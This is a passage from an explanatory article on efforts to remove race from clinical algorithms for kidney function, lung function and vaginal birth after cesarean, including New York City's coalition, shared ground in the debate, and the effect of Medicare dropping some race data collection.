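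New York City's health department runs the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms, which chose the algorithms for kidney function, lung function and vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) as its priorities. The department's evaluation of the coalition's first two years found that seven health systems had removed race from one of the three. Removing it from lung function algorithms was slower, and five of the eight institutions that chose to do so were still planning the change in 2024, according to DiMe.

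Hospitals that chose the VBAC calculator found that their staff seldom used it. Race still influenced how clinicians counseled women and managed labor, so the coalition turned to shared decision-making. Removing race from the calculator can't change the advice of doctors who don't use the calculator, and informal judgments about race are harder to audit than a published coefficient.

### Where both sides agree

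Hardly anyone in this debate defends race as a good measure of biology or wants to keep it once a better measurement is available. Kidney medicine offers an example of how to replace it. Manski and colleagues cite a study in which many race-free equations misclassified more patients than the race-based ones, but an equation using a different blood marker, cystatin C, did not. The equivalent in maternity care would be better records of blood pressure, earlier labors and access to care, or a blood test that makes the race term unnecessary.

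Both sides also have reason to want developers to report a model's performance by racial group. Supporters of race terms need those figures to show that a term improves care, and opponents need them to show that removing it did no harm. Bhakta and colleagues, whom Manski and colleagues quote, would stop using race to explain outcomes but keep recording it to reveal disparities and make study populations more representative.

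That agreement depends on someone collecting the data. In July 2025, Medicare's administrators stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) reports that dropping race from Medicare's mortality calculations could make thousands of dialysis centers appear better or worse without any change in their care. A maternity hospital that stopped recording race could not report its tools' performance by group.
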